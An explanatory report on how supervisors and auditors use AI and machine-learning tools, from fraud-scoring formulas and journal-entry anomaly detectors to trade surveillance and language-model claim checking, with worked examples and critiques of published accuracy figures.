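# AI in Financial Supervision and Audit: Finding Evidence, Reviewing It and Avoiding False Accusations Against Companies

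## What supervisors and auditors do, and where AI enters their work

Financial supervision is the oversight of banks, insurers, investment firms and securities markets by public authorities. Auditing is the independent examination of a company's accounts by an outside accounting firm, usually once a year. People in both fields spend much of their time searching records that are mostly in order for something wrong, such as a sale that a company booked too early or a purchase of shares just before a takeover announcement. For decades, software has helped them search. Many of the newer tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples, or large language models, which process and generate text.

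Such a tool produces a flag, which marks a company, transaction or statement that may deserve a closer look. A finding is a conclusion, by people with the authority to reach it, that a company broke a rule or misstated its accounts. Several steps lie between a flag and a finding, and supervisors or auditors can drop a company from review at any of them.

### Who can do what to a company

A supervisor is a public authority with legal powers over financial firms or markets, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its staff can question a company and, in a formal investigation, compel it to hand over documents and compel its managers to testify. If the evidence supports the case, the authority can seek or impose fines and bar individuals from certain roles. How much contact a company has with supervisors depends on its business. A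 bank needs a licence and is supervised continuously, including by inspectors on its premises. A manufacturer with listed shares deals with a securities supervisor mainly about what it tells investors and about trading in its shares.

An audit firm is a private business paid by the company it audits. It cannot punish anyone. Its influence comes from its access to the company's books and from the opinion it signs at the end of the audit on whether the accounts are fair in all important respects. If the auditor disagrees with one important item, or could not get enough evidence about it, it "qualifies" the opinion, accepting the accounts except for that item. In worse cases it rejects the accounts as a whole or declines to give an opinion. Lenders and investors read these opinions, and the SEC generally refuses accounts with a qualified opinion, so the threat of one is often enough to make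 a company correct its figures.

Audit regulators, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the US and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in the UK, set or enforce standards for auditors. Their inspectors open the files of completed audits and check whether the audit firm gathered enough evidence. The regulators can sanction a firm or an individual auditor. The PCAOB has no such power over the company whose accounts were audited. The FRC also has a separate team that reviews companies' published accounts and writes to them with questions.

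### One company, from data to published finding

Fennick is an invented listed company that makes garden machinery. In the last weeks of its financial year, it ships an unusually large number of mowers to distributors and books them all as sales. In the week before Fennick reports a profit above forecasts, three investors who have never traded its shares before buy heavily.

The supervisor already holds much of the data, including Fennick's filings, brokers' reports of trades and perhaps a complaint from a distributor. AI does clerical work at this stage. Wellington and Resch's *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* describes a prototype for a central bank in the Middle East. It turns complaints in Arabic or English, including handwritten ones, into structured records, each with a short summary in both languages.

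AI models then flag suspicious cases. One model compares Fennick's unpaid invoices with its sales and with those of similar companies, and gives it a high risk score. Another picks out the three investors. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, is building tools for cases like the second, according to a June 2026 speech by its chair, Amstad (*The Global State of SupTech*). A machine-learning model trained on known cases searches for suspicious trades in the period before a big price move. Network analysis then helps trace how inside information could have travelled from an insider to the people who traded. Italy's securities supervisor, CONSOB, and the University of Trento use language analysis to look for misleading sustainability claims in green bond documents. This cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes, according to Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global.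 Agencies also use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communication, as Davis reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026).

An analyst opens the flag and looks for an innocent explanation. If Fennick has just won a large retail chain as a customer, for example, the analyst may be able to close the matter without Fennick ever hearing of it. Supervisors place the "human in the loop" at this stage, meaning a person who directs, authorises or reviews what a system does. The work can be hard when the model gives a score without reasons. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a University of Cambridge group that studies supervisors' technology, gives the example of a system that flags a legitimate-looking payment as money laundering. To understand why, the supervisor might have to trace the result back through thousands of interacting parameters.

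Supervisors are also bringing AI into the review step. FINMA is testing a language tool that marks passages worth reading in the documents its staff receive before they inspect a financial firm. One model suggests anomalies, and a second, independent model checks each suggestion against the text to catch any that the first model made up. Staff see only the suggestions that pass this check. In June 2026 the tool was still a proof of concept. One central bank, which Fernández and colleagues interviewed but do not name, has deployed an agent, a system that carries out several steps towards a goal with some freedom in how it does so. The agent identifies high-risk areas at supervised firms and proposes next steps to the analysts, and a review that took a week now takes less than a day. Like CONSOB's ten minutes, this figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show how many of the agent's suggestions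 were right.

If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the supervisor opens an inquiry and writes to Fennick, asking for the distributor contracts and an account of the year-end sales. For many companies, this letter is the first sign that the supervisor is looking at them. AI can help staff compare the answers with earlier filings. If the answers do not satisfy the staff, the supervisor opens a formal investigation and uses its legal powers to demand emails and interviews. Such a case can produce far more documents than a team can read, so the natural use of AI is to search and sort them.

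Officials, a tribunal or a court make the finding after Fennick has had a chance to respond or settle. If the contracts show that distributors could return every unsold mower, Fennick should not yet have counted those mowers as sold, and its accounts were wrong. Amstad stresses that FINMA's staff make the judgments and remain responsible for them, and that the inspection tool never decides or acts by itself. Finally, the supervisor publishes the finding, naming Fennick, describing the breach and stating the penalty.

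Fennick's auditor follows a similar process with fewer steps. Auditors once relied mostly on samples, but the auditor's software can check every entry in the ledger and flag the bunching of sales at the year end. A member of the audit team then asks the finance director for contracts and delivery notes. If the sales were recorded too early, the auditor asks for a correction, and if Fennick makes it before the accounts are published, the public may never know. If Fennick refuses, the auditor qualifies its opinion, and the objection appears in the annual report even though there has been no investigation in the legal sense.

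### Words for right and wrong flags

Suppose a supervisor runs its tool on 100 companies, five of which have misstated their accounts. The tool flags ten companies, including four of the five.

The other six are false positives, flags on companies where nothing was wrong. Precision is the share of flagged companies that are real cases, here four in ten. Recall is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here four in five. The base rate is the share of real cases in the whole population, here five in a hundred. The false positive rate is the share of all innocent companies that are flagged, here six in 95. People often confuse it with the share of flagged companies that are innocent, which is six in ten here.

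The example assumes that somebody knows about all five cases, but a real supervisor knows only those that it or someone else has uncovered. The supervisor can estimate precision by following up its flags. Recall is much harder to estimate, because a company whose fraud nobody has found looks honest in the data.

### Why the tools spread

The most obvious reason supervisors turn to AI is the volume of data they handle. The 2008 financial crisis exposed how little usable data they had, and they responded by demanding far more of it. This left them with more to analyze, and international bodies began to recommend that they explore new technology, according to *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from CGAP, a think tank at the World Bank. (Suptech, or supervisory technology, is the technology supervisors use in their own oversight work.) A supervisor's material now includes returns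 from firms, news stories, internal bank files and earlier reviews, and mining it by hand "verges on impossible", according to *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

Staff shortages also encourage authorities to use AI, but make it harder to adopt. CGAP cites a survey in which nearly 90% of central banks said that recruiting had become harder over five years, especially in information technology and data science. An authority short of analysts has good reason to automate the first reading of documents, but building the tool and noticing when it goes wrong require data specialists, who are hard to hire. In emerging and developing economies, about 40% of authorities named a lack of data-analysis skills as a barrier to suptech.

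Legal requirements play little part in securities supervisors' decisions to adopt supervisory technology (SupTech). In early 2025, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities supervisors, asked 49 of its members about their motives. Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026) reports that efficiency was the most common motive, at 92%, followed by timeliness, at 80%, while only 14% mentioned a regulatory mandate.

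### How widely supervisors use them

Published adoption figures range from 2% to 85%. Most of that spread comes from what the surveys counted.

In advanced economies, 85% of authorities use suptech of some kind, against 53% in emerging and developing economies, according to CGAP's brief, which Starling Insights dated to July 2026 in *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech*. The brief's summary gives these figures for "AI-powered" suptech, but its body and Starling Insights give them for suptech in general, which is the safer reading. A tool can count as suptech without containing any AI, such as a portal through which banks file their returns.

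Both numbers come from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, the latest edition of the main survey in the field, which the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions published in December 2025. It covers four years and draws on data from 312 authorities, according to Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*. It counts 197 authorities in 140 countries with at least one live suptech tool, which Wellington and Resch compare with 54 authorities in 2022. The number has probably risen, but the size of the rise is doubtful because the Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) used a narrower definition of suptech than earlier editions, so the yearly counts may not be comparable.

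Fernández and colleagues, one of whom works for the survey's co-publisher, report that 36% of the 148 supervisors in the 2025 study called generative AI not yet applicable to their work, and 30% were at a first stage of exploring it. Another 16% were running pilots, and 16% had limited deployment. Only 2%, or about three authorities, had sustained deployment.

About three quarters of the 35 institutions that answered Central Banking's 2026 benchmark used some AI for supervision, up from 24.2% a year earlier, according to *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*. Summarising documents was the most common use. The sample is small, and because the figure covers any use of AI, an authority whose staff summarise reports with a language model counts the same as one that scores every listed company.

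The most useful data for Fennick's case come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities between October 2025 and January 2026, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The Centre asked about AI use task by task and separated pilots from full deployment, which is the closest measure of daily use in these surveys. The table shows the results for the tasks closest to the stages above. Each row excludes authorities to which the task does not apply.

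| Task | Authorities answering | Full deployment | Pilot or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating regulatory reporting | 110 | 5 (5%) | 19 (17%) |
| Handling complaints | 103 | 8 (8%) | 13 (13%) |
| Market surveillance and detecting misconduct | 74 | 7 (9%) | 16 (22%) |
| Supervision and inspection processes | 108 | 5 (5%) | 21 (19%) |
| Collecting evidence | 102 | 6 (6%) | 10 (10%) |

Market surveillance had the highest AI use of any task in the survey, but fewer than one in ten authorities had fully deployed an AI tool for it, and more than twice as many were still trying one out. The survey's 28 tasks do not include deciding a case or publishing the result.

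The survey also gives a better measure of the gap between rich and poor countries than the 85% and 53%. In advanced economies, 17 of 51 authorities had moved past pilots to wider use of AI, compared with 8 of 79 in emerging and developing economies. CGAP reports that none of the African authorities in a 2025 World Bank survey had yet used AI in core supervision. All these answers are about a year old or older, and the field moves quickly, so current use is likely to be higher. In June 2026, however, Amstad still described most applications as only partly in place.

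There is no comparable count for audit firms. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR, 2026) published a report on technology in audits, but cautions that its observations rest on information shared with it and are not a comprehensive assessment of the tools or how well they work. The FRC has issued guidance to audit firms on AI, and the SEC and the FCA have their own AI programmes.

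## How tools score companies from accounts and trading data

One of the models that flagged Fennick compared its unpaid invoices with its sales. Accounting researchers used formulas to make the same comparison well before supervisors had machine learning. The best-known formula, the M-score, requires only two years of published accounts and simple arithmetic.

### The M-score

In *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, Beneish (1999) studied how the accounts of a sample of companies that had manipulated their earnings differed from those of other companies. His model gives each of eight ratios a weight.

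To get the M-score, an analyst multiplies each ratio by its weight in the table, adds up the results and subtracts 4.84.

| Ratio | Weight | Calculation | What a high value may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRI, receivables | 0.92 | Unpaid customer invoices ÷ sales, this year over last year | The company booked sales that nobody has paid for |
| GMI, gross margin | 0.528 | Gross profit ÷ sales, last year over this year | Margins are shrinking |
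| AQI, asset quality | 0.404 | Share of assets other than current assets, property and equipment, this year over last year | The company recorded running costs as assets |
| SGI, sales growth | 0.892 | Sales, this year over last year | Managers are under pressure to keep growth going |
| DEPI, depreciation | 0.115 | Depreciation rate, last year over this year | The company is writing off equipment more slowly, which raises profit |
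| SGAI, overheads | −0.172 | Selling and administrative costs ÷ sales, this year over last year | Costs are getting out of hand |
| TATA, accruals | 4.679 | (Profit − cash from operations) ÷ total assets | Cash does not back the profit |
| LVGI, debt | −0.327 | Debt ÷ total assets, this year over last year | Loan conditions are getting harder to meet |

Seven of the ratios compare one year with the year before, so a value of 1 means nothing changed. The accruals ratio measures how much profit exceeded cash flow in a single year, and its neutral value is 0. According to CFA Institute (2013), the ratios for receivables, asset quality, depreciation and accruals capture signs of manipulation, and the others capture motives for it.

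The weights come from a probit model, a statistical method that chooses the weights that make the observed sample most probable. Some contradict the reasoning behind the ratios. Rising overheads and rising debt are supposed to be warning signs, but both have negative weights, so a company that borrows more gets a lower score.

A company where nothing changed from the previous year and accruals are 0 scores about −2.48. The usual cut-off is −1.78, and the formula flags any company that scores above it. A company with accurate accounts could be flagged if its sales grew by 60% after it won a national retail chain as a customer. In this example, the chain pays late, so unpaid invoices have grown faster than sales and the receivables index is 1.2. The company's profit exceeds its cash flow by 5% of total assets. Compared with the unchanged company, sales growth adds 0.54 to the score, accruals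 add 0.23 and receivables add 0.18. The total is about −1.53, which is above the cut-off.

A probit score also converts into a probability. The model estimates a chance of manipulation of just under 4% at the cut-off of −1.78, and about 6% at −1.53. So by the model's estimate, the growing company is very probably honest. Popular guides often get this wrong. AcadiFi's *What are the Beneish M-Score components*, for example, equates a score above −1.78 with a "high probability" of manipulation.

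The cut-off also matters a great deal. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied a cut-off of −2.2 to 25,468 Greek companies for 2011 and 2012 and flagged 8,486, or a third. That cut-off is only 0.28 above the score of a company where nothing changed.

### Models trained on past enforcement cases

Beneish chose his eight ratios, but a machine-learning model can search for its own combinations of figures if it has enough examples of companies that cheated and companies that did not. *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2020) describes such a model, which used 28 raw figures from each annual report, such as total assets, inventory and accounts payable. The examples of fraud came from the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, which are public notices about its accounting cases. The data covered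 146,045 company-years from 1991 to 2014, of which 964, or 0.7%, were fraudulent.

The method builds 3,000 decision trees in sequence. Each new tree gives more weight to the companies that earlier trees misclassified, and uses only a fraction of the honest companies so that they don't outweigh the few frauds. Bao and colleagues trained the model on reports up to 2001 and tested it on 2003, then moved both periods forward a year at a time until the test year was 2008. In each test year, they flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores. Across the test years, 16 of the flags were real cases, a precision of 4.5%. An older model with seven variables found nine, with a precision of 2.63%.

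Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reran the code and found a leak between the training and test data. Frauds often last several years, so a model trained on the first years of a fraud and tested on the last ones may only be recognising the company. Bao and colleagues knew this, and meant to relabel the early years of such frauds as honest in the training data. But 17 of their 413 cases had gaps in the data and two identifiers each, so the program treated each case as two separate frauds. For example, the model trained on the early years of Delphi's 2000 to 2004 case as examples of fraud, then flagged Delphi for the later years. Ten of the 16 correct flags came from these 17 cases. When Walker restored the original identifiers, the correct flags fell to nine and precision fell to 2.5%, slightly below that of the older model.

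Bao et al. first defended their approach, then published a correction in 2022. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) reports that, after the correction, the new model flagged ten real cases and the older model eight. The new model is still better at ranking companies overall. Given one real case and one honest company chosen at random, it scores the real case higher about 72% of the time. But on a measure that rewards placing real cases near the top of the flagged list, the correction turned its 75% lead over the older model into a 13% deficit. Little of the practical gain is therefore left for a supervisor with only enough staff to review the top 1% of the list.

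Gow also points out that the model predicts enforcement releases, which are a narrower category than fraud. Enron, for example, may never have received one in its own name, despite its notorious accounting fraud.

Newer benchmarks share this dependence. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) builds its test cases from the same SEC releases. For Japanese filings, *EDINET-Bench* (2025) compared the language models then available with conventional models, and a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, did best at detecting fraud. A simpler model in the same study relied heavily on company size. It was more likely to rate a company as honest if its total assets and income were large, which put small honest companies at a disadvantage.

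*Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does not rely on enforcement cases. It uses 42 figures and 22 ratios from 11,460 annual accounts of listed Indian companies to find accounts that do not fit the general pattern. It then lists the figures that made a company stand out, so the auditor knows where to start. To check the tool, the researchers used language models to find critical remarks in the audit reports, and labelled 19.8% of the accounts as suspect on that basis. The share in Bao's American data was 0.7%. Much of the difference must come from how each study defines a suspect account, since auditors make critical remarks far more often than the SEC brings cases, and a remark is much weaker evidence of a misstatement.

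### Earnings per share and the missing 4

The SEC's earnings-per-share initiative shows how a numerical pattern can lead to a finding about a company. Earnings per share is profit divided by the number of shares, and companies usually report it in whole cents. Fox Business' *SEC probes whether companies rounded up earnings* gives the example of a company that reports 55 cents if it earned 55.4 and 56 cents if it earned 55.5. Investors often sell when a company misses analysts' forecasts by a single cent, so managers have a reason to look for the extra tenth of a cent. At a company with 100 million shares, that takes only $100,000 of additional profit.

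Companies round earnings per share to the nearest cent, but anyone can recover the tenths of a cent by dividing the profit by the number of shares. If nobody adjusted the figures, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the tenths place about 10% of the time. *Quadrophobia* (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009) found too few 4s. The law firm Davis Polk (2018) puts the share of 4s at 8.5% between 1980 and 2013. The digits 2 and 3 were also too rare, and digits from 5 upwards too common, as expected if companies just below the rounding point were raising their figures to round up to the next cent. The pattern did not appear in other financial figures, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of arithmetic.

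The evidence is much weaker for any single company, because an honest company has about a 12% chance of showing no 4s in 20 quarters. Among 1,000 honest companies, about 120 would show none over those five years. Chance is a less likely explanation when the record is longer. Dell showed no 4 from its stock-market listing in 1988 until 2006, according to the consultancy AlixPartners' *Four is the loneliest number*. Over 18 years of quarterly reports, chance would produce that in roughly one company in 2,000. Dell later restated several years of results, and in 2010 it settled SEC charges that it had misled investors.

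The pattern can also arise innocently because accounting rules give managers some discretion over when to recognise revenue and expenses. A finance team whose result lands just below the boundary may recheck an estimate it would otherwise have left alone, and correct it properly. Grundfest and Malenko acknowledge that the pattern may result from proper accounting, but they found that it still predicts restatements, SEC enforcement and shareholder lawsuits. The later journal version, *Quadrophobia* (2022), found the pattern stronger where executives' pay depended more closely on the share price.

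In 2018 SEC enforcement staff asked at least ten companies about adjustments that could have raised their earnings per share. According to a Fox Business source, SEC economists had already repeated parts of the study and found similar results. The first two cases followed in September 2020. The SEC (2020) attributed them to "risk-based data analytics" but did not say which pattern had drawn its attention. The pattern may have been missing 4s, but AlixPartners notes that both companies had also met or slightly beaten forecasts for several quarters in a row before a sharp drop.

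The first company was Interface, a carpet manufacturer in Georgia. It reported 31 cents a share for the third quarter of 2015, matching analysts' forecast. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Interface, Inc* (2020), the first internal draft of the accounts was two cents short. The controller told his staff to find "a pick up of about 740k", and later that day they cut the expense for a stock grant by $628,000. The next draft was still slightly short. He and the chief financial officer then had staff reverse the $225,000 set aside for a consultant's bonus, although the company was contractually bound to pay it. That added 0.2 cents, enough to round up to 31. The SEC concluded that, with proper accounting, Interface would have missed the forecast by four cents.

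An outsider could have seen from the published figures that Interface kept meeting its forecasts, but the finding rests on draft accounts, internal forecasts and written instructions, which the SEC could get only by investigating.

The second company, Fulton Financial, is a Pennsylvania financial group that owned mortgage servicing rights, which entitle the holder to collect borrowers' payments for a fee. In two quarters when Fulton was on course to meet or beat forecasts, it kept an allowance against the value of these rights that conflicted with the valuation method in its filings. In mid-2017 it reversed the allowance, which added a cent to earnings per share in a quarter when it would otherwise have missed forecasts. To establish this, investigators had to compare the method Fulton described with the one it used.

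Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Fulton paid $1.5 million for reporting, record-keeping and control violations. Interface paid $5 million, and its case included a fraud charge based on negligence, according to Covington's *SEC Targets Small Accounting Adjustments in First Enforcement Actions* (2020). Such a charge does not require proof of intent.

The SEC has since found other uses for AI. It reported 60 internal uses in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2026), but the paper's examples, such as tracing digital-asset transactions, do not include scoring company accounts.

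### How auditors test every journal entry

Interface's staff made their adjustments by hand at the end of the quarter. Auditors look for such adjustments when they test journal entries, which record transactions and adjustments in a company's ledger. The international standard ISA 240 requires this testing, but one year's ledger can hold hundreds of thousands of lines, and a team can examine only a few of them closely.

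The traditional tool is a set of rules. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) tested four rules on an artificial ledger of 51,076 entries in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*. The rules flagged the 1,000 largest amounts, cash payments above €1,500, entries recorded at least ten days late, and entries from nights and weekends. The researchers had planted 573 anomalies that the rules were bound to find. The rules also flagged 10,019 normal entries, about 17 for each planted anomaly.

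The researchers then added an isolation forest, which splits the ledger at random until each entry stands alone. Unusual entries tend to separate after only a few splits. On its own, the forest found 554 of the 573 anomalies. Keeping only the entries that both the rules and the forest flagged cut the false positives to 1,214 but missed 19 anomalies. The best result came from feeding the outcome of each rule into the forest as extra information, which found all 573 with 1,881 false positives. An auditor would still open more than three normal entries for each anomaly, and a real ledger could easily be worse, because people who commit fraud try to make their entries look routine.

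In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted anomalies in four real ledgers. These were extreme amounts, extreme payment periods, unusual pairs of accounts, and accounts the company had never used, on either side of the entry. On the largest ledger, with 279,975 postings, three detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies among their first 100 postings, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were of a single kind, postings whose main account was new to the ledger.

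This happens because these detectors learn the regular structure of the ledger, try to rebuild each posting from it, and give a high score where the rebuilding fails. Each account has its own column in the data. The detectors can't rebuild a column that only one posting uses, so that posting scores high. An auditor who stopped after 100 postings would have seen almost none of the extreme amounts or odd pairs. A different detector, which measures how far each posting lies from its nearest neighbours, found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds.

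In a test on an artificial ledger with eight kinds of anomaly, retraining a detector on the results of the auditor's earlier reviews mostly helped it find more anomalies of the kinds it already found. The number of anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68.3, while the number of kinds rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

Fennick's year-end sales would be hard for any of these tools to detect, because they score entries one at a time. Each shipment of mowers is an ordinary amount in a familiar account on a working day, and only the number of shipments is unusual. *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) describes two ways to address this. One is to add up the entries by week or month, forecast the totals and flag large deviations. The other is to treat the entries as a network of accounts and look for unusual connections. Checking weekly totals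 this way would probably reveal Fennick's bunched shipments, but it would also flag an honest maker of Christmas decorations every autumn unless the forecast used data from earlier years.

### From orders and trades to alerts

The other flag in Fennick's case, on the three investors, came from trading data. The FCA handles a billion rows of data a day, according to its chief executive, Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. Surveillance software first turns such rows into a single time sequence of orders, changes, cancellations and trades from different trading venues, and links them, where it can, to the people behind them. Then it runs a separate test for each kind of abuse.

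A typical test for insider dealing starts with a price move. Suppose Fennick's shares jump by 12% on the morning of its results, while the rest of the market barely moves. The software lists everyone who bought the shares in the previous ten trading days and scores each buyer by how unusual the purchase was for them and how much they gained. Index funds and regular holders get low scores. Three buyers who had never traded the share before bought heavily and made a quick profit, so their scores cross the threshold for an alert. A link between them and someone at Fennick, such as a shared address, would move the alert up the queue.

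Tests for manipulation use the orders themselves. In spoofing, a trader places large buy orders without intending to complete them, sells at the higher price they create, and then cancels them. The software searches for that sequence within a short time. In wash trading, the same person is on both sides of a trade to create a false impression of activity, so the software compares who owns the buying and selling accounts.

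Honest trading can look much the same. Market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day, cancel large numbers of orders whenever prices move. The three newcomers may have read the same newspaper article about garden machinery. An analyst can see from trading data that they bought at a convenient moment, but needs messages, phone records or interviews to learn what they knew. With a higher threshold, the tool would flag fewer honest traders but miss insiders who buy in small amounts.

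FINMA's model, which learns from known cases, replaces some of these hand-set thresholds. The FCA is considering a larger change. Rathi said it was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. Such an agent could gather the day's news and the trader's history before an analyst opens the alert. He did not say how many alerts the FCA's current systems produce or how many are wrong.

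## How language models check company statements against evidence

Suppose Fennick writes in its annual report that AI now inspects every mower it builds. An official who doubts this has to look for evidence outside the company's accounts and share trading records, perhaps in job advertisements, patent filings or the company's own videos. Language models can do much of that searching, and can repeat it for thousands of companies.

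### From a sentence to a score

The software first splits the document into single claims, because a sentence can be partly true. If Fennick adds that the inspections have halved its warranty costs, that is a separate claim, and evidence against it does not count against the claim about inspections.

The software then retrieves evidence for each claim. A common method converts the claim and every available passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and keeps the few passages whose lists are closest to the claim's. Later steps don't use the lower-ranked passages, even if one of them would have confirmed or refuted the claim.

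A language model next compares the claim with each piece of evidence and labels the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or doing neither. Researchers call this natural language inference. The difference between "contradicts" and "neither" matters a great deal to the company. A video of workers inspecting every mower by eye would contradict Fennick's claim, but the absence of a video would not.

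The software combines the labels into a score for the whole document, for example by taking an average that gives important claims more weight. A reviewer then looks at the high scores and the evidence behind them. Lonkar (2026) argues in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that the reviewer needs the exact text, its place on the original page, the row and column a figure came from, and any conversion the software applied. The reviewer can then reject the software's reading and still have the original. The proposal is theoretical and has not been tested in a trial.

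### CMID, a tool for finding exaggerated AI claims

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes CMID, a tool that follows these steps to look for "AI-washing", which means misleading investors about how much AI a company has or uses. The data cover 4,892 companies listed in mainland China from 2019 to mid-2025, with 88,412 records that each describe one company in one quarter.

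CMID extracts an average of 14 claims about AI from a company's reports and earnings calls. For each claim, it retrieves the five most relevant images or video clips the company published and estimates how likely they are to contradict the claim. It also measures how much of the evidence supports the claims and how firmly the company worded them.

Companies control their own pictures and videos, so Wen and Guo added evidence that is more expensive to fake. The model uses 68 figures on each company's AI patents, advertisements for AI jobs, research spending and computing equipment. It condenses these into a "technical grounding" index between 0 and 1, and combines all the evidence into a risk score from 0 to 100.

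The published formula for that last step can't be complete. It takes a weighted sum of four indices, using positive weights, and converts it so that a sum of 0 becomes a score of 50 and any sum above 0 becomes a higher score. If all four indices run from 0 to 1, as at least two do, no company could score below 50, but one of the paper's examples scores 12.1.

To train and test the model, Wen and Guo needed to know which companies had exaggerated, and they labelled the data in three stages:

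1. A simple rule picked 21,847 candidates. In each, the company wrote about AI more often than three quarters of its industry did that year, but invested in AI less than three quarters of its industry.
2. Six experts, including two former enforcement officers of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), read 6,000 of the candidates and 2,000 other cases.
3. Wen and Guo compared the labels with CSRC enforcement records, which contained 1,247 firm-quarters with confirmed violations.

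In the finished dataset, 10,972 firm-quarters, or 12.4%, have the AI-washing label.

Wen and Guo trained the model on data up to 2022 and tested it on data from 2024 and 2025. Against the labels, the model had a precision of 0.891 and a recall of 0.874. On the enforcement cases, which they kept out of training, its precision was 0.812 and its recall was 0.891. In a small trial with 14 analysts, those who received CMID's evidence reports caught more of the real cases.

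Adding the patent, hiring and spending data raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.818 to 0.882.

### The factory with 12 production lines

Wen and Guo's main example is an unnamed manufacturer. The company wrote in its annual report that its AI system for spotting defects was fully deployed on all 12 production lines, was 99.7% accurate and had cut the cost of quality control by 43%. Its own demonstration video showed an inspector manually checking the parts the system had flagged. CMID put the probability of a contradiction at 0.891. It also found no AI patent applications in the previous eight quarters, no advertisements for AI jobs, and research spending near the bottom of the industry. The grounding index was 0.04, and the final score was 87.3.

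The paper presents this as a high-confidence detection but does not report that the CSRC or anyone else confirmed it. Every piece of the evidence has a possible innocent explanation. The company wrote that it had deployed the system, and it could have done so while keeping inspectors to check what the system flags, as supervisors do with their own tools. A factory that bought the system from a supplier would need no AI patents and few AI engineers, and its research budget could be small. Patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, so a supervisor who ran the tool when the report came out would miss most applications filed in the previous two years. The video is irrelevant to the 99.7% and 43% figures.

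A supervisor could settle much of this by asking for the purchase contract and the defect logs from the 12 lines. CMID had neither, because it uses only public information.

The company that scored 12.1, a software firm, made similar claims. It had published detailed diagrams of its system, filed 14 AI patent applications in a year, and sharply increased its advertising for AI jobs. The two scores may differ partly because one company builds AI and the other buys it.

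Wen and Guo also analysed 400 of the model's errors. Of the false positives, 41% were early-stage AI companies with ambitious but sincere plans and little to show yet in patents, hiring or equipment. Of the missed cases, 38% were companies that had produced diagrams and videos to match their exaggerated text, which was the most common type.

Wen and Guo warn that a wrong flag could damage a young company's chances of raising money. They recommend using the scores only to decide what experts should look at first, with a more cautious threshold for early-stage companies. Records of equipment purchases are less complete for small companies. Wen and Guo expect this to make the tool miss more small offenders, but it could also harm honest small companies, since a missing record may look the same as missing equipment.

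### What CMID's accuracy figures rest on

Candidates were selected for labelling partly because of their low AI investment, which the model also measures. The grounding index has the most influence of any index on the final score. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from relearning the labelling rule.

This can't be the whole explanation. A program that flagged all 21,847 candidates would have a precision of about 50% at most, because only 10,972 firm-quarters were labeled as AI-washing. An older method that, much like the rule, compares talk about AI with patents and research spending reached a precision of only 68.4% on the same test. But Wen and Guo do not explain how roughly half of the candidates, or more, were ruled out. The experts read only 8,000 of the 88,412 cases, so at least 2,972 of the AI-washing labels must have come from somewhere else. If they came from a stricter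 version of the same rule, the model could have learned that version instead.

The enforcement cases are a better test because the CSRC decided which companies had broken the rules. The model did well on them, flagging about 1,111 of the 1,247 cases (a recall of 0.891).

The precision on this test is much harder to interpret. All 1,247 cases were confirmed violations, so every flag among them was correct, and precision would have been 1 if the test had contained no other cases. A precision of 0.812 implies that the tool also flagged about 257 cases without a confirmed violation. Wen and Guo do not say how many such cases the test included or where they came from. The tool flagged about one in five of them if there were 1,247, but only about one in 300 if the test included every firm-quarter without the AI-washing label (more than 77,000). Wen and Guo suggest that many of these flags are borderline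 cases that have not led to enforcement, but give no evidence.

Some other figures in the paper don't fit together either. The paper puts the precision of the labels at 87.6% against the enforcement records. But 1,247 confirmed cases could account for at most 11% of the 10,972 labels, so the 87.6% must refer to a smaller sample that the paper doesn't describe. The abstract gives CMID's lead over its latest rival as 11.3 points, while the results table gives 14. A supervisor considering the tool would have good reason to retest it on cases that its own staff had read.

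### How a language model can create a false lead

In the factory example, the evidence was real, but it was unclear what it proved. A language model can also get the evidence itself wrong.

A language model may produce a quotation that appears nowhere in the document it cites. This is one of the easiest errors to catch, since ordinary software can search the document for the exact words.

Misread tables are harder to notice. Accounts often print negative numbers in brackets. In Lonkar's example, a bank statement shows a payroll payment as (480,000), and software that drops the brackets records it as money coming in. A misplaced decimal point turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Standard measures of text recognition count such errors as one or two wrong characters, no worse than a misspelt word.

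A model may also copy figures accurately but from the wrong table. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to report how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. The agent used the wrong income table and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had actually risen by 65.6%. A supervisor who compared the agent's answer with Walmart's own statements could have suspected the company of hiding a decline.

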